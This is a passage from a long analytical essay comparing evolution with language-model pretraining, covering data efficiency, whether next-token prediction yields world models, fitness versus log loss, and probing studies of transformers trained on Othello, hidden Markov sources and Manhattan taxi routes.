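Pope objects to the analogy because in evolution, nearly all the learning happens within individual lifetimes and is lost at death. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. AI developers don't use billions of times more computation on each training run than on choosing its design, and then throw the result away. Humans partly avoid this loss by passing on what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation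 learns passes to the next, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Language models learn from the written part of that culture, which neither a genome nor a newborn brain contains.

Amodei places pretraining between evolution and human learning because networks begin with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has regions with particular inputs and outputs. Pretraining therefore has to supply some of what evolution gave us as well as what we learn from experience. He places a model's learning within its prompt between long-term and short-term human learning. Zador had made a similar point about networks that learn from labelled examples, suggesting that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for the process as "supervised learning".

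The middle position best fits what pretraining has to achieve, but pretraining's method is closer to lifetime learning because it changes the connections directly and keeps the changes. The genomic bottleneck therefore has no real equivalent in pretraining, and we can't infer from its tightness whether a network's parameters are under more or less pressure to compress than an animal's synapses.

### The incentive to build a general learner

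Evolution might still have favored general intelligence more strongly than gradient descent does. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, argues that animals face many different tasks, often against rivals, in a world "where failing at any task means death". A language model can fail to count the letters in "strawberry" without any such consequence, so its abilities are more uneven.

A related argument is that gradient descent may leave more room for narrow fixes than natural selection does. A mutation affects an animal throughout its life and spreads only if it helps on balance across everything the animal does, while gradient descent averages changes that would each have helped with particular passages. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a batch of 10 million tokens covers more subjects than any animal meets in its life, and changes that help with one passage but hurt others tend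 to cancel out. Mutations can also be narrow fixes, as a rat's inborn aversion to fox urine shows.

Zador gives a reason to doubt that evolution usually favours general learners. If two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth while the other starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, the first will win because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated this with their digit-reading networks, making the chance of survival at each step depend on accuracy. Within several dozen generations, individuals with inborn skill completely replaced those that had to learn from scratch.

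Learning is useful when conditions change faster than a species can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. So selection favours learning only what an animal needs, which is why most insects rely mainly on instinct. Humans learn more than they need, so the danger of failing can't by itself explain general intelligence.

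### How much language a child needs

If evolution found a better way to learn, people should need less experience than language models do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much.

Some of the gap exists because these models learn much more than people do. Nobody reads enough to know law, medicine and dozens of languages as broadly. People also receive information through their senses, which Patel estimates is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. He doubts that this sensory information explains the gap, because people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

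Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law to argue that size can't close the gap. The part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* is

*A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Computation grows with *N* × *D*. When developers divide a fixed budget between the two in the best way, the first term is *b*/*a* times the second. An infinitely large network would eliminate the first term. It could then reach the same total loss with a smaller amount of text, *D′*, where

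*B*/*D′*^*b* = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^*b*

and therefore

*D*/*D′* = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

The saving is a factor of about 8.5 with the original constants, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, and about 7 with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, 0.3478 and 0.3658. Both are far below 50,000. The calculation applies only to networks of the kind used to fit the law, which mostly saw each passage once. It supports Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve, but it doesn't rule out a better design or training method.

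### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to find such methods, in which all entrants get the same small amount of text. The main limit is 100 million words, and a harder track allows 10 million. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares the 100 million words with what a person might encounter in their first 13 years. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a report on the first round, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) noted that large language models typically needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data than children and still did worse than people on many tests.

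*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which teams with the larger limit could show their networks at most a billion words, including repeats. The most successful entries changed the network's design or the way it trained. One winner learned to restore text corrupted with noise, another divided its work among specialised sub-networks, and a third learned by reinforcement from a larger model's feedback. The standard to beat in the text-only tracks was the previous year's winner, which combined next-token prediction with filling in missing words. Plain next-token prediction doesn't seem to be the best way to learn when data are scarce.

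Even these networks couldn't reliably learn from a prompt, an ability that makes large models seem quick to learn. The organisers had hoped to replace some of the tests with ones that give a model its instructions in the prompt, but found that the models had too little training for this. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least ten times what a child hears. Amodei's answer to the data problem is that trained models adapt well within a long prompt, but that ability therefore depends on the quantity of data that needs explaining. According to BabyLM, the fourth round, at the EMNLP conference in 2026, keeps the limits on data and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

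One possible explanation for the gap is that evolution had already done our pretraining. Patel replies that the genome has no room for it, since a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The experiments with small networks weaken this reply, because a genome could store a highly compressed version of useful starting weights. But the genetic information that separates us from chimpanzees, which don't learn to talk even when people raise them, must be much smaller than the genome. Our lineages split about 6.5 million years ago, and at the 600-bit limit, selection could have added at most about 20 megabytes in the roughly 260,000 generations since. That is enough for changes to how the brain grows and learns, on top of much older inherited structure, but hardly enough for broad knowledge of the world.

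### Many connections and little experience

Hinton contrasts brains, which have many connections and little experience, with language models, which have few connections and a lot of experience. This suggests why they might learn so differently. The table gives rough numbers for both, using Patel's estimates for people and frontier models.

| Learner | Connections or parameters | Experience | Connections per word or token |
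|---|---|---|---|
| Person, words only | 100 trillion | 200 million words | 500,000 |
| Person, all senses | 100 trillion | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Roughly 100 to 10,000 |
| BabyLM baseline | 120 million | 100 million words | About 1 |
| Frontier model | 5 trillion | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 0.5 or less |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 0.005 |

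The difference is so large that pretraining almost certainly puts more pressure on each connection than a lifetime of learning does, even though a synapse isn't equivalent to a parameter and most synapses have nothing to do with language. On this measure, language models do have to compress more than humans do. The tight bottleneck in humans comes earlier, between the genome and the newborn brain.

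But people forget most exact wording and learn new skills from a few examples, even though their brains have room to memorise what they hear. This counts against the idea that a shortage of room makes a learner general. Either the brain's inherited way of learning explains the difference, as Patel thinks, or its spare connections help it generalise, as Gwern has proposed. To match the brain's ratio of synapses to words heard, a network trained on the 100 million words of BabyLM would need 50 trillion parameters, about ten times Patel's estimate for a frontier model.

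## What prediction and survival each reward a learner for knowing

A learner's capacity determines how much it must compress, but what it should keep depends on how it is scored. A language model is scored by its loss on human text, and a genotype by the number of offspring its carriers leave. The fifth premise is that a compact enough account of human text is a general model of the world. That can be true only if a low loss requires knowledge of the things people write about, and not just of how they write.

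### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever argues for this premise using a detective novel. In a conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagined the last page, where the detective is about to name the criminal. The next word is the name, so a network that can predict it must have inferred the criminal's identity from the clues. Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and thinks a network learns more about the people and events behind a text as its predictions get more accurate.

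Suppose a murder mystery has six equally likely suspects. The culprit's name carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of surprise for a reader who hasn't solved the case, but only 0.15 bits for one who gives the culprit a probability of 90 percent. Solving the murder therefore reduces the loss on the name by about 2.4 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that lowers the average loss, which is perhaps 3 bits per token, by 0.000024 bits.

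In a related argument, Gwern wrote in a 2020 essay on scaling that a network's loss falls fastest while it learns which letters and words are common, and then grammar. After that, it predicts text worse than a human reader by only a small fraction of a bit per letter, but to close that gap it has to do things such as remember facts and follow an argument.

A nearly perfect predictor would have to know how to solve the murder, but a real network may not learn to, since the reward for solving it is so small. A network can also get part of the reward more easily. If it learns that the culprit in such novels is never one of the first two people the police suspect, it can rule out two of the six names and save 0.6 bits, about a quarter of what it would save by solving the murder. That rule is about how people write detective novels and would be no use in a real investigation.

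### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Finzi and colleagues point out that a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, so the novelist never has to solve the case. Yudkowsky makes this point more generally in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, using lists of numbers as one example. Someone who writes "3,599, 59, 61" can pick two prime numbers, multiply them and put the product first, but someone predicting the line from left to right sees 3,599 and has to factor it. Similarly, scientists writing a results section only have to report how their experiment turned out, while a predictor has to anticipate it. People also make mistakes without knowing why, but predicting a particular mistake requires understanding the person who makes it.

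Yudkowsky concludes that a network can keep lowering its loss long after it has reached human ability. Most of his readers accepted this, but several objected to his stronger statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One reviewer replied that greater than human intelligence would also help with the task of being human, since more intelligent people are better at it. Another reader said that practically every task is harder than being human in this sense, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant.

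On that reading, the argument shows only that there is room to improve. A network with limited capacity does best by learning whatever saves the most bits for the effort, which is unlikely to be factoring large numbers. Predicting what one's own senses will detect next also has no upper limit on skill, so the argument doesn't show that language models have a special advantage over brains.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

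Finzi and colleagues developed a theory based on the difference in difficulty between producing data and predicting them. This difference hardly matters to a predictor with unlimited time, which could factor a number by trying every possible pair of primes. Real networks can't do that, so the theory measures information relative to a learner with limited computation.

It starts from the two-part code, which adds the length of a model to the length of the data encoded with it. For data *X* and a limit of *T* steps, the best program *P* is the one that runs within the limit and has the smallest value of

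length of *P* + average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*))

The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data. The remaining bits, which still look random to a learner with this limit, are the time-bounded entropy. The table gives an invented example with a million-bit file.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to encode the file | Total | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 million |
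| Medium-sized statistical model | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | 100 million |
| Large statistical model | 300,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 500 million |
| Exact simulation of the source | 2,000 | 400,000 | 402,000 | 1 trillion |

With a limit of a billion steps, the medium-sized model gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. With a limit of a trillion steps, the simulation gives the smallest total, and the epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits.

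Like the area under the loss curve, epiplexity is close to zero for random data and for very simple data. It is also close to zero for well-encrypted data, because no learner without the key can find a pattern in a reasonable time, even though a short program may have produced the data.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. These are rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the networks learned almost at once, so there was little epiplexity. Rule 30 produces patterns that look random, and the networks made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, a sign of high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, so the length of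 the program that generates data doesn't determine how much a limited learner can learn from the data.

### Inferences that the generator never makes

Finzi and colleagues imitated the detective novel by hiding some of the information that had produced the data. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, removed the first few cells of the starting row, and trained networks to predict the result from the remaining cells. The program that generates the data only has to run the rule forwards, but a network predicting it has to infer which hidden cells would explain the part of the result it has already seen.

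Three hidden cells allow eight possible starting rows, which leaves 3 bits of unavoidable surprise over the whole result. The networks reached this minimum, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if they were checking every possibility and discarding those that didn't fit. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, as long as there were few enough for the networks to solve the problem.

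Another experiment required an easier inference. The generator made a random table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, then used it to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The networks saw the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, they had to use the visible probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Their final loss matched the best possible result for a predictor that does both. They learned to use the visible entries first and later learned to estimate the others, a skill the generator doesn't use. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was visible, because only the mixed case requires both skills.

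These are the clearest demonstrations that a network trained only to predict can learn to reason backwards from evidence to cause. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor's program can be than the generator's, but they haven't proved it. They also designed their data so that the network couldn't reach the lowest loss without making the inference. In human text, a network can often save most of the bits in easier ways, such as by knowing the conventions of detective fiction.

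### When more computation gives a simpler program

More computation usually lets a network find more structure. Finzi and colleagues created an exception with rule 54. They compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity grew with more computation. They were probably learning to recognise the shapes that travel along the row and what happens when two collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Those networks had probably learned the short rule and were running it.

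Finzi and colleagues consider this case uncommon. To do the same for natural data, a network might have to simulate the world from the laws of physics, which no real computer could manage.

The experiment gives the fifth premise some support, but it also changes what "compact" means. A learner without enough compute to run the underlying rule does best with a longer program that contains facts about shapes, speeds and collisions. Human knowledge is similar. Weather forecasters think about fronts and pressure systems because they can't track every molecule of air. So if prediction leads to a general model of the world, we should expect that model to be a large collection of useful concepts rather than a short set of laws.

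### Why text teaches more than pictures

Finzi and colleagues also estimated the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most and images the least, although images contained the most information in total. More than 99 percent of the information in the images, mainly exact pixel values, was random to these networks. Epiplexity was also highest for language in a larger-scale estimate based on published scaling laws and a trillion tokens of each kind of data. The epiplexity of images rose considerably when each token represented a larger visual pattern instead of a pixel.

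This may help explain why training on text leads to such broad abilities, but the link between epiplexity and ability is loose. In a chess experiment, networks trained on the same games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, so predicting the position only required following the moves. The other gave the position first, so the network had to work out how the game could have led there. The position-first format had a higher loss and more epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of network were equally good at chess puzzles, but the position-first networks were much better at judging which side was ahead.

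A low loss therefore doesn't always mean that a network has learned more. Still, the extra structure helped with only one of the two tasks, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a network will do well at any particular new task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, regardless of what that structure is about.

### Which differences in the world affect the loss

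Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asks which facts a network must keep track of to reach the lowest possible loss. The theory starts with a list of possible states of the world, each of which makes some next tokens more likely than others. A representation sorts these states into groups and treats all the states in a group alike. The best loss it allows is

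unavoidable surprise + average bits lost by merging states

A predictor that merges states into groups loses bits because it uses one average prediction for each group instead of a separate prediction for each state. It loses none only if the states in each group lead to the same next-token probabilities in practically every context that occurs in the training text. A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish states that lead to different next-token probabilities in that text, but it can merge any others without raising its loss.

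This result supports the fifth premise only for the world as people describe it. If every text in the corpus repeats the same mistake about a medicine, a network can reach the lowest possible loss by repeating it. In Dalla Riva's experiments, very small transformers trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well than the languages they were trained on. They did worst on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script, and also disagreed with each other most about it.

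Dalla Riva then adds a penalty for complicated representations. Suppose a group contains two kinds of state, with a share λ of one kind and 1 − λ of the other. Splitting the group is worthwhile if

average bits saved per token > β × *h*(λ)

where β is the strength of the penalty and *h*(λ) is the number of bits it takes on average to record which kind of state is present:

*h*(λ) = λ log₂(1/λ) + (1 − λ) log₂(1/(1 − λ))

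For example, suppose a tenth of the text about an obscure edible mushroom is really about a deadly lookalike. Recording which species a passage is about takes *h*(0.1), or 0.47 bits. The two kinds of passage describe the same colours and habitats, and the next word depends on the species only once in 10,000 tokens, where the text says whether the mushroom is safe. Knowing the species saves 0.47 bits there, or 0.000047 bits per token on average, so the network should merge the two species if β is above 0.0001.

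If half the passages use British spelling and half use American, recording which one a passage uses takes 1 bit. If the spelling completely determines one token in every 100, knowing it saves an average of 0.01 bits per token, so the distinction is worth keeping until the penalty β reaches 0.01. A penalty one hundredth as large is enough to remove the distinction between a meal and a fatal poisoning.

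Knowing the mushroom's species helps prediction even less across a whole corpus. If one token in a billion comes from text about the mushroom, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 15,000 such tokens, and knowing the species saves about 0.7 bits in total. Even an ideal compressor wouldn't store the distinction, because storing it would take more bits than it saved. The loss depends on how often a mistake occurs in the text and how surprising the right word is, but not on what happens to a reader who believes the mistake.

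Dalla Riva doesn't claim that real training minimises this penalised loss, so the calculation shows which facts are at risk rather than which ones networks lose. People also tend to write more about deadly mushrooms because they care about them, which partly corrects the problem in real corpora.

Some important distinctions have only a weak effect on the next token even when they are common. Dalla Riva's examples include whether a mathematical argument is valid and whether a program is correct. A later stage of training that tests these distinctions directly can make them worth keeping. Ordinary text may also be enough if it contains the right evidence. In one experiment, small transformers learned to predict computer code without labels showing which code was valid. Dalla Riva then compared their loss on valid code with their loss on code whose brackets had been shuffled. Networks trained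 on code without brackets predicted both equally well. The gap in loss was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code included brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did.

### What information is worth to a lineage

Biologists can also measure the value of information in bits, using how fast a lineage grows. Suppose that every year is either wet or dry, with equal probability, and that a plant's seeds suit one kind of year or the other. The lineage's long-run growth rate, in doublings per year, is

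Σ *p*(*e*) log₂(average offspring per seed in year *e*)

where *p*(*e*) is the probability of each kind of year. The logarithm appears because growth multiplies from year to year, so a single year with no survivors ends the lineage. The value of a cue, such as soil temperature, is the difference between the best growth rate with the cue and the best without it.

Suppose the cue reveals exactly what kind of year is coming, which is 1 bit of information. A seed that suits the year leaves four offspring. The table shows how the cue's value depends on what happens to the other seeds.

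| Offspring of a seed that doesn't suit the year | Best growth without the cue | Best growth with the cue | Value of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

When the wrong kind of seed always dies, the cue adds one doubling to the lineage's growth for each bit of information it carries. In that case, survival scores a lineage exactly as log loss scores a predictor. If 70 percent of years are wet, the lineage grows fastest when 70 percent of its seeds suit wet years, just as a forecaster gets the lowest loss by giving a wet year a probability of 70 percent. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) describes a similar result in a model that treats fitness as a likelihood, where the mix of types in a population evolves to match the probabilities of its environment.

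In the other rows, the cue carries as much information but is worth less to the plant. Under log loss, the cue would earn full credit in all three. A cue's value in doublings cannot exceed the information it carries about the environment, and it is zero if the plant would do equally well with or without the cue.

Selection can therefore favour a distinction that barely affects log loss. Suppose that one in 50 foragers who can't tell the two mushrooms apart dies before having children. A variant that can tell them apart then has an advantage of about 2 percent. In a population of 10,000, that is about 200 times the smallest advantage selection can reliably act on. But in a species that never eats mushrooms, selection wouldn't preserve the ability, however easy the difference is to see.

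### Useful and accurate perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes further, concluding that selection drives accurate perception to extinction. *The Interface Theory of Perception* reports simulations in which accurate perceptions were never fitter than equally complex perceptions tuned to fitness, and were usually less fit. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide how the machine works.

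For example, an animal might have to choose between two patches of food, each with an amount anywhere from 0 to 100, when it can sort amounts into only two categories. It needs a medium amount, from 25 to 75. An animal with the categories "medium" and "extreme" finds a suitable patch unless both are extreme, so it succeeds 75 percent of the time. An animal with the categories "low" and "high" can estimate the amount of food more accurately, but half the patches in each category are suitable, so it succeeds only 50 percent of the time.

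The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* replies that an animal's needs change. Perception that fits those needs perfectly one day may leave the animal unable to tell the right amount from a badly wrong one the next. If the animals in the example came to need more than 50, the one that did better before would do worse.

| Categories | Needs 25 to 75 | Needs more than 50 |
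|---|---|---|
| Medium and extreme | 75% | 50% |
| Low and high | 50% | 75% |
| Four equal ranges | 75% | 75% |

An animal with four categories does well in both cases but needs 2 bits instead of 1. Hoffman's result holds for perceptions of equal complexity, which rules out this solution. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) also finds cases in which a representation with less information gets a higher payoff. But it notes that adding distinctions while keeping all the old ones cannot lower the best possible payoff unless the extra distinctions have a cost.

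In 2021, Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues went beyond simulations and proved that, in their model, an animal that acts to maximise its expected payoff always drives out one that first settles on the most likely state of the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) examines whether this kind of fitness needs truth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a leopard in a bush. The truth-first animal decides that there is no leopard and walks past, while the fitness-first animal stays away because of the 10 percent risk. But the fitness-first animal also needs to know how likely a leopard is to calculate its expected payoff. The proof is therefore a good argument against ignoring uncertainty, but a weak one against having an accurate model of the world. Hoffman's conclusion is more plausible in the cases where animals can get by with shortcuts that need no such model.

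In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva tries to reconcile the two sides using the same mathematics as for language models. If an animal has only one task, selection can favour perception tuned to that task. If it must use the same perceptual system for many tasks, selection favours keeping every distinction that affects fitness in any of them, as far as the animal's capacity allows. Simulations by Marlene Berke and colleagues in 2022 had also found that selection for many tasks favours accurate perception. Perception can still lose distinctions that never affect fitness.

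In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman and colleagues make the more radical claim that space, time and physical objects are the wrong terms for describing reality. Hummel objects that if this were true, nobody could ever know it. Counting the distinctions an animal keeps can't settle whether they are right, because categories can separate all the right cases and still misdescribe them. If Hoffman is right, language models have the same problem, because the people who wrote their training text used the same terms.

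### How broad each kind of knowledge is

*Convergence Towards World-Models* disputes the view that selection for survival leads to narrower knowledge than prediction does. It argues that any selection pressure should produce a broad model of the environment, because a system doesn't know at first which features affect its score.

The same post gives a reason this might not happen. A system usually finds a rough substitute for what it is rewarded for well before it understands its environment. If the substitute earns most of the reward, a better method would add little and may never replace it. For example, a frog that snaps at any small moving object catches enough flies, even though it can't tell a fly from a pellet.

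Evolution can get around this limit by producing animals that learn through prediction. If the human brain learns this way, as Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten, it adjusts to details that have never affected anyone's survival, such as the next note of a familiar song. The contrast is therefore sharpest between pretraining and evolution, and much weaker between a language model and a person.

Log loss rewards every distinction that helps to predict some part of the corpus, from the rules of contract law to the spelling of "colour", and it counts every bit equally. Fitness rewards only distinctions that change how many offspring survive, in proportion to how much they change it. Pretraining therefore pushes a network towards much broader knowledge than natural selection pushes a genome, which is the strongest theoretical point for the fifth premise. But how much a network gains from learning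 something depends on how often people write about it, and people write far more about celebrities than about keeping one's footing on wet rock, which a young mountain goat has to do within days of birth.

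## Tests for world models in networks trained on prediction

Log loss rewards broad knowledge of the world, but a network may not learn everything the loss rewards. Researchers have therefore looked for world models inside networks trained on prediction. In this field, a world model usually means an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which the network uses and which holds beyond its training cases. Each part of this definition needs a separate test.

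### What counts as evidence

The easiest test is to record the network's internal activity on many inputs and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the true state from that activity. Researchers often report the result as R², the share of variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may even have computed the information itself. A list of chess moves determines the position on the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a network that had only stored the moves. Most researchers therefore use linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, and run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, read the latitude of street intersections from a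 trained network with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 from a network with random weights.

Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by editing that representation. They keep the input the same, change the network's internal activity so that it encodes a different state, and check whether the output changes to match. For example, if a network that gives directions starts giving them from a different street corner after the edit, it was relying on its representation of the corner.

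A network with a world model should also behave coherently on new cases, and predicting the next step correctly is weak evidence that it does. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Only long sequences reveal that it doesn't track the board. A test of the next move can't distinguish an empty column from one with ten discs in it, because both have room for another disc. They differ only at the 991st additional disc, which fits only in the column that started empty.

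### Othello boards

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, mostly using 20 million randomly generated games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network's top choice was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

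Li and colleagues then used probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. When they edited the activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game. Their probes had to be nonlinear, but Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that linear probes work if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. These categories are more useful because the network predicts moves for both sides.

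The networks in these experiments passed the first two tests, and many people took this as proof that next-token prediction produces world models. Vafa and colleagues later tested the coherence of two of these networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. Both had done equally well on legal next moves and on probes. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly when the experimenters replaced some of its moves. The one trained on championship games failed immediately, and it usually allowed different continuations after two openings that led to the same board. Championship games cover only a small part of what can happen on a board, which may be why that network learned less about the rest.

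### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but text usually doesn't fully determine the situation that produced it. The best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each possible situation and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it reads. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit, and a reader starts at an unknown point in the cycle. The table shows what the reader should believe after a few digits.

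| Digits seen | Next step is the 0 | Next step is the 1 | Next step is random | Next digit is 1 | Digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 33% | 33% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

The last two rows have the same prediction for the next digit but different belief states and different predictions for the digit after that. A network that tracks belief states should represent the two cases differently.

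Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources of this kind, known as hidden Markov models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. One source had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the network's 64 internal numbers. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a probe fitted to only a fifth of the cases still recovered it on new data. When the experimenters shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the probe put every point in the middle of the triangle.

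Another source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was trained only to predict the next token, but it had kept information about tokens further ahead, presumably because later predictions would depend on it. For this source, Shai and colleagues had to combine the activity of all the layers to find the full pattern.

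A follow-up examined how a transformer computes these beliefs. Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, but a transformer layer reads all the earlier tokens at once through attention, the part of the layer that combines information from different positions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention could do under this restriction. It can start from the belief of someone who has seen nothing and add a separate correction for each token:

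belief ≈ starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

The corrections should shrink by the same factor for each step back in the sequence. With three hidden states and a probability *x* of switching to each of the other two, the factor is 1 − 3*x*. If *x* is 0.15, a token counts 0.55 times as much as the next one and about 5 percent as much as the one five places later. The attention patterns in trained networks closely matched these predictions. The rest of the layer then turned the rough sum of corrections into something close to the correct belief.

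*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends this research to data with several hidden sources. The networks represented a separate belief about each source, in nearly perpendicular directions. This saves space because a single belief covering five independent sources with three states each would need 243 probabilities, one for each combination, while five separate beliefs need only 15.

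### Hidden variables in ordinary text

These sources are far simpler than language, and nobody knows the true hidden variables behind ordinary writing. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary text while the experimenter nudged its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction had a 95 percent chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours.

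A transformer of 110 million parameters then learned to predict about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear probe of its activity identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the model that wrote the text. Most of this accuracy didn't depend on learning the ring. Another network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 52 percent on the same documents. But only the first network's representations of the eight directions formed a ring. The correct order fitted these representations better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, although the ring accounted for only 38 percent of the variation among them.

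In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states that had not been planted in Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. Levinson grouped the model's features and kept 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with four corners. If such a shape represents a belief, the position inside it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test for points near the corners or in the interior.

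Editing the activity gave weaker results. Most groups did no better than randomly assembled ones, and only one had both a positive result on the prediction test and a higher editing score than every random group (0.42, against at most 0.36). That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, but its advantage in prediction disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a mixed belief should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

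Probes of large models have had clearer success with fixed facts. For example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2. But representing a fixed location doesn't require tracking a changing situation. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Michael Lepori and colleagues that language models can build a useful representation from a prompt and then fail to use it. The evidence for belief states in large language models is therefore still limited, though it is strong in small networks.

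### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested coherence on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on taxi routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes varied slightly, as if traffic had changed the travel times, and a third on random wandering. The networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on up to 4.7 billion tokens.

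The compression score in the table measures whether a network treats two routes alike when they lead to the same corner and have the same destination. It should accept the same continuations after both, and a network with a perfect map would score 1. In the last two columns, the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one to simulate detours.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
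|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest route on 97 percent of trips that were not in its training data when there were no detours. But replacing one turn in a hundred made nearly a third of its routes fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the routes the third network produced. The map included streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional random errors couldn't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

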